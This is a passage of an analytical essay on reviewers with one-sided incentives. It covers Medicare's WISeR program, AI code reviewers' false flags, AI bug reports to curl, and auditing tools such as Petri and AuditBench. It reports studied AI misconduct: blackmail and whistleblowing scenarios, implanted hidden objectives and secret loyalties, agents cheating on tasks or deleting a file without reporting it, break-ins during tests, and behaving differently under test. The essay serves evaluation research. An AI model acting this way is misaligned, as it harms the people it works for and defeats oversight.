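CMS argues that unnecessary care harms patients as well as taxpayers. An unneeded operation can cause complications. CMS cites a study estimating that treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients. It also points to an earlier prior authorization program for routine ambulance rides, in which refusals did not lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

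Both findings support checking some requests in advance, but they are weaker evidence for WISeR. Providers the government prosecutes are probably not typical of doctors who order steroid injections. The ambulance scheme shows that Medicare can refuse some services safely, but not what happens when a reviewer keeps a share of the savings.

The better argument for the payment formula is that doctors also have a one-directional incentive. Traditional Medicare pays them for each service, so they gain by doing more. A reviewer who gains by refusing services might balance that incentive. Dewatripont and Tirole make a similar case for opposed advocates. A reviewer on a fixed fee might approve everything to save effort, much as their impartial investigator has little reason to search for evidence.

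But their advocates argue before a separate decision-maker, whereas a WISeR company both opposes the request and decides it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request, but only to the same company. To reach a formal appeal, the doctor must first treat the patient, bill Medicare and be refused payment. Few doctors are likely to risk that for an expensive procedure, so a low number of appeals would not show that the refusals were sound. Neither side has a reason to speak up for a patient who needs a treatment that no doctor has requested.

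Medicare can also save money without refusing care. On the day WISeR began, CMS changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90 per cent in 2026. KFF, a health policy research group, says in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* that these savings are likely to be far larger than any from WISeR's reviews of the same products. A lower price can still discourage doctors from offering a treatment, but it doesn't require anyone to judge each patient's request.

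CMS may extend WISeR to more states and services, unless Congress stops it. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions. Wrongly refusing these could do far more harm than wrongly refusing a steroid injection, so under the threshold rule for unequal costs, a reviewer should need much stronger evidence before refusing them. But the payment formula would give the company more reason to refuse them, because its fee rises with the price of the treatment. On the same terms as before, refusing a $50,000 course of cancer treatment would earn the company $9,700.

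## AI code reviewers asked to find faults

Running a short program on a set of tests usually shows whether it works. Researchers can therefore give an AI reviewer programs that pass their tests and count how many it rejects.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen tested five AI models on more than 700 small programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The models judged the programs one at a time, without running them.

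Each model worked under three prompts. The first asked whether the code met the requirement and wanted only "yes" or "no". The second also asked for a short explanation. The third told any model that answered "no" to explain why and then fix the code. None of the prompts said that the code contained a fault, and a model could always approve it. These are the results for HumanEval:

| Model | False flags, verdict only | False flags, with explanation | False flags, with explanation and fix | Missed bugs, verdict only | Missed bugs, with explanation and fix |
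|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 17% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 7% | 5% |

GPT-4o's results changed the most between the shortest prompt and the longest. On HumanEval, its false flags rose from 43 to 120 and its missed bugs fell from 4 to 0. On MBPP, false flags rose from 184 to 451 and missed bugs fell from 19 to almost none. The longest prompt therefore produced about 19 extra false flags for each extra bug caught on HumanEval, and about 14 on MBPP. If a false flag costs $50 and a missed fault $950, as in the earlier example, the longest prompt saves money on MBPP and roughly breaks even on HumanEval. But half of the programs in these tests were buggy. If only one in ten were, both ratios would be nine times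 as high and the longest prompt would lose money on both benchmarks.

GPT-4o missed no bugs in either collection once it was asked for an explanation. Also asking for a fix raised its false-flag rate on MBPP from 74 to 88 per cent, though there were no more bugs to catch.

Claude and Gemini shifted less. On MBPP, Claude's false flags rose from 59 to 62 per cent and Gemini's from 35 to 40 per cent. Unlike the other models, Mistral became more lenient when asked for an explanation. Its false flags fell on all three collections, and its missed bugs on HumanEval doubled to 15 per cent. But when the prompt also asked for a fix, Mistral rejected more correct code than it had at the start. Every model produced more false flags with the longest prompt than with the shortest on every collection.

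### The faults that models described

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half alleged faulty logic, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. Another 14 per cent relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. About 13 per cent alleged a mistake at the edge of a range, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and 12 per cent misread the requirement. Few models complained about style or speed, so most of the false flags were claims that the program would give wrong results.

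The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93 per cent of those cases it rejected a program that it seemed to approve in its explanation. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, usually by approving a program while describing faults in it. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to detect these contradictions, including its own, so the counts are approximate.

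The models were also better at describing what a bug did than at identifying its cause. When they correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the recorded symptom at least 91 per cent of the time, but matched the recorded type of bug only 38 to 75 per cent of the time. A developer who trusted such an explanation could start by looking for the wrong kind of mistake.

### Mistakes in the answer key

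Farrag audited the programs before repeating the experiment with newer models. MBPP's 533 pairs contain only 91 different programs labeled as correct, each used about six times, so GPT-4o's 451 false flags on MBPP concern at most 91 programs. Eight of the 91 were incorrect because they failed stronger tests, and those eight appear 46 times in the collection.

More than half of the distinct "buggy" programs in MBPP would not run, mostly because of faulty indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore. With the indentation repaired, 28 of them matched a program with no known defect. A model that approved one of these was following its instructions, but Jin and Chen's scoring counted the approval as a missed bug. Some of GPT-4o's 19 missed bugs may be such approvals, in which case the stricter prompts helped even less than they seemed to.

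Mistakes in the labels also inflated the measured effect of the prompt. In Farrag's experiment, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the rate of false flags by 5.4 percentage points before the final correction of the labels and by 2.2 points afterwards. Much of the difference came from programs that fail only on extreme numbers. If those count as correct, the increase is 3.7 points. Farrag checked the programs that reviewers had rejected most closely, so the corrected rates may be slightly too low.

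### Newer models

Farrag's six reviewers, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, made far fewer mistakes than the older models. Under the original scoring method, they rejected 15 per cent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 20 per cent when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The averages for Jin and Chen's models were 42 and 61 per cent.

The richer prompt multiplied false flags by similar factors in the two studies, 1.37 and 1.45. In relative terms, the newer models may be almost as sensitive to the prompt, but they start from a much lower error rate. Farrag also changed the sampling settings and the method of accessing the models, so we can't credit the whole improvement to better models.

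In two model families, the richer prompt raised the false-flag rate less for the stronger model. The rate rose by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus and the smaller Qwen 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but a team that has seen this problem with a weaker reviewer could reasonably try a stronger one.

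Both studies used short, self-contained functions. A reviewer of a large project has to work out how a change affects code elsewhere, and often has no complete written requirement to check the change against. These difficulties could lead to more missed bugs, more false flags, or both.

### Reasons before the verdict

Jin and Chen's prompts asked models for a verdict first and an explanation second. *RTLReviewBench*, the study of hardware designs mentioned earlier, tested whether this order matters. Its standard form also put the verdict first, and in 15 responses the model's explanation supported the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, approved a circuit and then explained why the circuit was wrong.

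The study then tested each change separately on three of the weaker models. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step, but leaving the verdict first, tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false flags. Asking for reasons can therefore make a reviewer more accurate if it writes them before the verdict.

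Jin and Chen designed two similar prompts in an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). The first tells the model to list everything the program must do, check the code against each item, and only then decide. The second tells it to describe separately what is required and what the code does. Neither prompt requires the model to propose a fix. Both direct it to look for requirements the code meets as well as those it doesn't, which makes them closer to a two-sided review.

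Even a neutral instruction doesn't guarantee balanced errors. Reviewers in the hardware study were asked only to judge the design, and they could abstain. Across all twelve models, they rejected 325 correct designs and missed 59 faulty ones, although correct and faulty designs were equally common.

### Wording that suggests a fault

The most direct test of a one-directional instruction would be to show reviewers the same code and change only the question, from "Is this correct?" to "Find the bugs". Jin and Chen's prompts come close, but they all use the same neutral question and differ in what the model must produce afterwards. Shahriar and colleagues varied the wording, as described earlier, which mainly changed how readily the models flagged code.

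*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tests a stronger suggestion, a false accusation that correct work has a fault. Depending on the task, the agent has either inherited the work or just done it itself. The accusation doesn't say what to do about the supposed fault, so the agent is free to check first and change nothing. The experimenters score the final state of the work. According to Farrag's summary, agents damaged correct work in all six kinds of task, including coding.

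Unlike a request to look for bugs, an accusation gives an agent a reason to believe that something is wrong. The damage in these tests is therefore probably an upper limit on the damage a one-directional instruction alone would do. Reassurance may have less effect. Farrag cites another study in which telling two AI judges that a program had passed all its tests did not significantly change their verdicts.

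### Testing the proposed fix

A reviewer who proposes a fix also provides a way to check the complaint. If the original program is faulty and the fix is good, the two should behave differently on some input. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both programs on the collection's tests and on extra inputs, which GPT-4o generates from the requirement. It acts only when a reviewer has rejected a program and supplied a fix:

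| Original program | Proposed fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Drop the flag |
| Passes | Fails | Drop the flag |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the flag |
| Fails | Fails | Let the reviewer try again, up to twice, then keep its verdict if nothing is settled |

Suppose a reviewer complains that a sorting function mishandles repeated numbers and rewrites the function. If both versions sort every test list identically, including lists with repeats, the complaint was probably unfounded.

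The filter cut the average false-flag rate across the five models from 55 to 16 per cent on HumanEval, from 69 to 29 per cent on MBPP, and from 51 to 24 per cent on QuixBugs. It also let a few more bugs through. GPT-4o's rate of missed bugs on HumanEval rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent, and four of the five models missed bugs in a further 2.5 per cent of the QuixBugs programs, which have fewer tests.

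The filter is itself one-directional, because it re-examines only rejections. That is reasonable when reviewers make far more false flags than misses, but it would not help a reviewer that makes far more misses than false flags. The second row of the table is also open to doubt, because a reviewer whose fix fails may still have noticed a real bug.

Farrag found a more basic fault in the published code, which defined MBPP's tests but never ran them. Any MBPP program that loaded therefore counted as passing, including 252 buggy ones, and the MBPP result depended mainly on comparing outputs on the extra inputs. When Farrag ran the tests with the newer models, the filter removed 62 of 195 false flags. The false-flag rate fell from 12.5 to 8.6 per cent, and the rate of missed bugs rose from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

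Many of the flags the filter kept were justified. In 82 cases, the original program and the fix gave different outputs. Farrag checked these against the requirements and found that the fix was right in 57 cases and the original in 2. The rest were unclear or involved inputs that the requirements didn't allow. The filter removed 30 of the 58 flags on programs with no known defect.

If the filter needed good tests to run, a team that had them could test the original program instead. To address this objection, Farrag gave the filter only the examples printed in the requirement. It worked just as well, mainly because most of its decisions came from comparing the two programs on new inputs. But many requirements in real projects include no examples that a computer can run.

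An AI reviewer allowed to run code may not use that ability to check whether the faults it reports are real. Farrag had a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs. It caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 that counted as correct. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of them, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken. It ran the program as submitted only once.

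Developers need to test the fixes too. Of 121 fixes that reviewers proposed for programs with no known defect, 35 failed their tests or didn't run. A developer who accepted one of those 35 without testing it would add a bug in response to a false flag.

### The case for a suspicious reviewer

Older AI reviewers often made the opposite mistake, approving faulty code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge about 2,700 Java and Python functions, most of which AI models had written. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, approved half of the faulty ones. A prompt that encourages suspicion could improve a reviewer like that.

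Tests that rely on planted bugs may also make missed bugs look rarer than they are. People created many of Jin and Chen's buggy programs by inserting a fault into working code. In *RTLReviewBench*, the twelve models missed 9 of 504 planted faults, but 28 of 504 faults that AI models had made by accident in the same designs. A planted fault may stand out because the code around it is sound, whereas an AI model's mistake tends to appear in code that looks plausible throughout. A team that chose its prompt from tests with planted bugs could therefore undervalue prompts that tell the reviewer to look for faults.

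OpenAI could adjust the trade-off between catching more bugs and reporting fewer false ones in CriticGPT, a model it announced in 2024 to help people find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the model learned to write critiques that identified such bugs. The system generated several candidate critiques and scored them, and one setting controlled how much credit a critique received for flagging more passages. At higher settings, the system caught more bugs but also reported more invented or trivial ones. Farrag cites the same research for the finding that longer critiques can contain more invented defects. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and invented fewer.

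That setting works like the threshold in the earlier cost formula. A user can raise it for pacemaker software and lower it for a holiday photo album. Jin and Chen's longest prompt also made reviewers stricter, but a developer who added "and fix it" to a request would have no reason to expect that effect.

### Security reports to the curl project

The curl project shows how fault-finding affects the people who have to read the results. Curl is free software that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. A small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for each confirmed vulnerability (a bug that an attacker could exploit).

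The bounty worked well for several years. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000. But senders lost almost nothing when a report was wrong, and AI made reports quick to write. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg says that the share of reports the team confirmed fell from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent in 2025. For every confirmed vulnerability, the team now read at least 19 other reports, up from about six. Some reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened.

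Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. He had considered charging a fee to submit reports, which would have made false ones cost money, but thought it would also deter people with real findings.

The reward was probably only part of the problem. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but saw no comparable increase in reports. Some AI-assisted reports to curl were good even then. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news site quoted in the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

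Report quality then improved sharply in the spring of 2026. Asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg replied from his account, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared, although every recent report had involved AI. AI tools still had trouble telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, which human reporters also find difficult.

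A scan in November shows how much this distinction matters. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which the project had asked to join, sent curl a list of 45 "security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the findings that the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 11 per cent were real vulnerabilities and 91 per cent needed fixing. The scanner could have classified more of these as ordinary bugs, a category in which it reported 23 other findings. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the 11 per cent figure. In the one finding that was completely wrong, the scanner recommended replacing curl's correct method with one that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

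The project has had a better experience with Aisle, a security company whose engineers use their own AI tools. Over about a year, their work led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits their detailed and accurate findings, "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Aisle's engineers have also contributed several dozen changes to the code.

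Aisle also found bugs that other AI reviewers had missed. In August 2026, Stenberg reported that scans with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more to report. According to the company's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Aisle then sent 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities. That is 21 per cent, about twice the rate for OSS-Scanner. The comparison is rough because the project's standards were changing and Aisle had already searched the code for months. Aisle also uses different AI tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human screening.

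If a company's engineers screen findings before sending them, they do much of the assessment work that maintainers would otherwise do. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), slides for an October talk, Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours or days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. At three hours each, the 45 findings from OSS-Scanner would take 135 hours to assess.

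Most of the problems OSS-Scanner found were real, but users had typically never run into them. Two weeks after the list arrived, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing. Stenberg was glad to have them reported, but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

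## AI agents that audit other models for misbehaviour

Before releasing a model, AI companies need far more reports of its misbehaviour than people can produce by hand, so they have other AI models do much of the searching. These reports are harder to check than software bug reports, which a developer can test by running the program, because the model may respond differently each time and people may disagree about whether a response was wrong. Anthropic released a tool for this searching, called Petri, in October 2025. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and anyone can run it on other language models.

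### How Petri runs an audit

A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction that describes in ordinary language what to test. For example, a researcher testing whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals might put it in charge of email at a fictional company. An AI model called the auditor then plans the scenario, writes the company's emails and invents software tools for the model being tested, called the target. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The exchange can run for many turns, and the auditor can rewind it to try a different message. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher reads the transcripts that the judge rated most concerning.

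The choice of seeds is the first step that directs the search towards misbehaviour. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, gives the tool's purpose as detecting "concerning behaviors", and most seeds create an opportunity for one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the library from 111 seeds to 181, suggests trying draft seeds on older models because they misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to learn whether a scenario can elicit the behaviour, but it makes the average score depend on how many tempting scenarios the library contains. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of runs on 60 tempting seeds and never on the other 121. Its overall rate is about 10 per cent. If the library gains another 60 tempting seeds, the rate rises to about 15 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges that the mix of seeds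 is largely arbitrary and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

The auditor adds to the effect by pursuing promising leads. If each message has a 2 per cent chance of provoking misbehaviour, an auditor that rewinds and tries ten different messages has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That is the success rate of a determined search, whereas an ordinary user who sends one such message would see the misbehaviour 2 per cent of the time.

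A lower score is better on all of the judge's scales except "admirable". Some of the scales cover opposite faults, such as cooperating with a harmful request and taking drastic steps that nobody asked for. But a judge that works through a long list of faults may start to see them more readily, as AI code reviewers did when the wording of a task suggested a problem.

People start with the transcripts the judge rated worst, so they can correct its false flags, but nobody opens the transcripts with the cases it missed.

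### What the worst transcript can show

Anthropic ran each model in the second version of Petri on all 181 seeds with two different auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model. Suppose that a model has the same chance of serious misbehaviour in every run, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The search would then find:

| True rate of misbehaviour | Chance of at least one bad transcript | Expected number of bad transcripts |
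|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 97% | 4 |
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 36 |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 181 |

The worst transcript from the 1 per cent model could be as alarming as the worst from the 50 per cent model. An auditor could tell those two models apart by reading the ten worst transcripts from each, but could not tell the 10 per cent model from the 50 per cent model this way, because all ten would be bad in both cases.

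Noise in the judge's scores makes the worst transcript even less informative. Suppose that all 362 transcripts deserve a score of 0.15 for misaligned behaviour, and that the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 362 such errors averages about 2.9 standard deviations, so the top transcript would score about 0.44. In Petri's first trial, the models' average scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Noise alone could therefore make the worst transcript from the best model look like an average transcript from the worst one, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. Anthropic later had three judges from three developers score every transcript. If their errors were independent, averaging their scores would cut the top score in this example to about 0.32.

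Anthropic argues that an individual case of misbehaviour is informative regardless of the averages. That is right, because a confirmed transcript shows that the model can behave this way, much as one failing input proves a program wrong. But unlike a program, which usually fails every time on the same input, a model may misbehave once and then behave well a hundred times, so a developer also needs to know how often it misbehaves.

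Rerunning the scenario is an easy way to estimate how often the model misbehaves in it. The researcher can send the same messages that led to the bad response 100 more times. If the model misbehaves in 3 of the 100 runs, the true rate for that scenario is probably between 1 and 9 per cent. The researcher has to exclude the first transcript from the count, because they chose the scenario for its result.

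### Whistleblowing about clean water

Petri's early runs produced several cases of a model trying to report apparent wrongdoing by the organization it worked for. A reader of only those transcripts might conclude that the models were strongly disposed to prevent harm. Anthropic tested this by changing the scenario.

The target worked as an autonomous agent in a fictional organization and received a routine task, such as summarizing documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files. Anthropic ran seven models on the original scenario and on four altered versions, each with one element removed. Removing the target's explicit freedom to act on its own generally reduced whistleblowing the most. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Scores also fell when the organization's leaders were not complicit or when there was no wrongdoing, but by smaller and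 less consistent amounts.

In some scenarios, the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Models sometimes tried to report it anyway. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar story, in which an employee finds a secret and exposes it, more than trying to limit harm.

The harmless versions are controls for interpreting the transcripts. Suppose a model reported toxic waste in 80 runs out of 100. If it reported clean water in only 5, the harm would explain most of its behaviour, but if it reported clean water in 60, the story's structure would. An auditor who had run only the toxic waste version could not tell these models apart.

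But they do not measure the accuracy of Petri's judge. To do that, researchers would need to take transcripts in which people agree that the target behaved well and count how many the judge marked as concerning.

### Auditors tested on models with known faults

A more direct way to test an auditor is to give it a model with a planted fault. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Since every team examined the same faulty model, the exercise couldn't show how often they would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in a sound model.

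Anthropic's auditing agents, introduced later that year, automated this kind of work. One agent investigates a model with a range of tools, and another holds hundreds of conversations with it to see how it behaves. *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software company Maxim AI, reports that each agent identified the planted quirk in 7 out of 10 models. With ten models, each agent's true recall could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. All ten models had a quirk, so this test had no clean controls either.

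A third agent builds a test for a behaviour that someone already suspects. According to VentureBeat, the agent can distinguish models with an implanted behaviour from models without one, so this experiment did include clean controls. The agent's tests gave the expected result in 88 per cent of runs, and most of the failures involved the three subtlest behaviours. But the success rate doesn't show how many of the failures came from wrongly flagging clean models.

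Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models that lets researchers compare auditing tools on many faults. They implanted 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, each in four models, and trained the models not to confess when asked. They found that a tool that works well by itself may not help an AI agent that has to decide when to use it.

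| Test | Targets | Clean controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 1 faulty model | None | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| Investigator and red-teaming agents | 10 faulty models | None | Each found 7 of 10 quirks |
| Evaluation agent | Models with and without planted behaviours | Yes | 88% of runs as expected |
| AuditBench | 56 faulty models | Only for behaviours a model lacks | Compares auditing tools |

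Researchers could still use AuditBench to study false accusations, because each model is a control for the 13 behaviours it doesn't have. An agent that accused every model of all 14 behaviours would find all 56 faults and make 728 false accusations, but it would get a perfect score if researchers counted only the faults it found. These comparisons can't show what an agent would report about a model with nothing wrong.

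The missing false-positive rate strongly affects how far an auditor's findings can be trusted. Suppose that 2 per cent of new models have a secret loyalty, and that an auditor finds 70 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound models, a flagged model has a 59 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. Adding 20 ordinary models to a collection like AuditBench, without telling the auditors which they were, would at least help distinguish a false-positive rate near 1 per cent from a very high one.

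Some newer work looks for what has changed in a model rather than what is wrong with it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model with a reference version from before its latest training. One method looks for the main direction in which training changed the model's internal weights. The other exaggerates the differences between the words that the two versions are likely to produce, so that a suppressed behaviour shows up in the text. In principle, this search is less one-directional because it can reveal an improvement as easily as a fault, though it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

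Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at recognizing when an agent cheats on a task. The benchmark's tasks therefore contain planted shortcuts, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. Researchers could also run an AI judge on the transcripts and count how often it misses a planted shortcut that the agent took or reports one that the agent didn't take.

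### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism of research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, and argued that both fields relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, and lacked control conditions and a clear theory of what they were testing.

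In the ape research, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people took this as an invented name for the animal, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. To decide between these readings, researchers needed a record of all the combinations she produced, including the meaningless ones. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. An AI auditor that gives the target model a goal, a threat and a convenient means of blackmail may be prompting it in a similar way.

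Researchers who study scheming have some good answers to their critics. The whistleblowing experiments used control conditions. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode also used them in a 2026 study of cheating, which ran 22 models on the same 23 tasks under three prompts. Single cases can also justify further investigation, as Anthropic argues. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the company's blackmail experiment was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". That aim is reasonable, but it supports the critics' view that such results are weak evidence of how models usually behave.

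Events since 2025 have also answered part of the criticism. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from a research group that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody. Researchers no longer need fictional companies to show that this can happen. However, the cases are selected. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations and left out many other attempts at cheating, so the collection doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

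Not every serious incident involves scheming. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks, but found no attempt at concealment. An auditor looking for scheming could easily see it in those transcripts anyway.

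### When an audit finds little

Controls are just as necessary when an auditor reports no misbehaviour, because the developer needs to know whether the auditor would have detected any.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment unknown to the company is unlikely, given the results of its alignment assessment. How strongly a clean result supports that conclusion depends on the assessment's recall, meaning the share of severely misaligned models it flags. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being severely misaligned before it is assessed, and the assessment never flags a sound model.

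| Recall of the assessment | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Passing an assessment with 10 per cent recall would give the developer very little evidence that a model is sound. If the assessment also flagged 10 per cent of sound models, passing it would provide no evidence.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking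 the text.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because a model might behave differently if it recognized a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. Its confidence that the risk was low rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on how much misbehaviour the assessment caught, but a few weeks of use would mostly reveal common or conspicuous problems.

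A search can also miss cases because it leaves out relevant transcripts, as happened when Anthropic looked for break-ins like the four described above. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out, in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

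Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small check. A search with 50 per cent recall would find all four about 6 per cent of the time, so the result mainly rules out recall well below one half. Even that conclusion holds only if the four incidents were typical. Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the wider search, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

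The same problem affects conclusions drawn from METR's collection of incidents. METR says that routine monitoring could have caught every incident it counted, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But someone has to notice an incident before it can be added, so the collection would look much the same if there were others that monitoring could not catch.

An audit can miss rare misbehaviour even if its judge is perfect. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has a 70 per cent chance of not misbehaving in any of 362 runs. If customers then give it a million similar tasks, it will misbehave about 1,000 times.

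Planted faults may give too high an estimate of recall, because they can be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in the hardware study discussed earlier. Comparing the findings of two independent auditors gives another estimate. Suppose the first finds 20 genuine cases, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's cases, so its recall is probably about 50 per cent. That would put the total at about 30 cases, of which the two together have found 25. If both auditors tend to miss the same subtle cases, the true total will be higher.

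Methods like this could reduce the uncertainty but would not eliminate it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour in general or only on the tests.

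### Rates over fixed scenarios

The security company Gray Swan takes a different approach from Petri. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests every model on the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheats. It repeats each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent's task is to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

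The cheating rates run from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A list of the worst transcripts would have hidden this difference, since both models cheated at least occasionally. Because Gray Swan's method counted only 0.8 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs as cheating, it can't have wrongly flagged more than that share of them. It may still have missed other runs in which the model cheated, and the score doesn't limit how many.

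The choice of scenarios still affects the scores. With 25 scenarios, replacing one in which a model never cheats with one in which it always does would raise its score by 4 percentage points. That is small compared with a gap of 62 points, but much larger than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1 per cent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, whereas Petri's seeds are public, which makes its audits easier to check but also to train for.

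The scenarios also do not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the claim that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may well be true, but testing it would require running the same models on comparable tasks with higher stakes.

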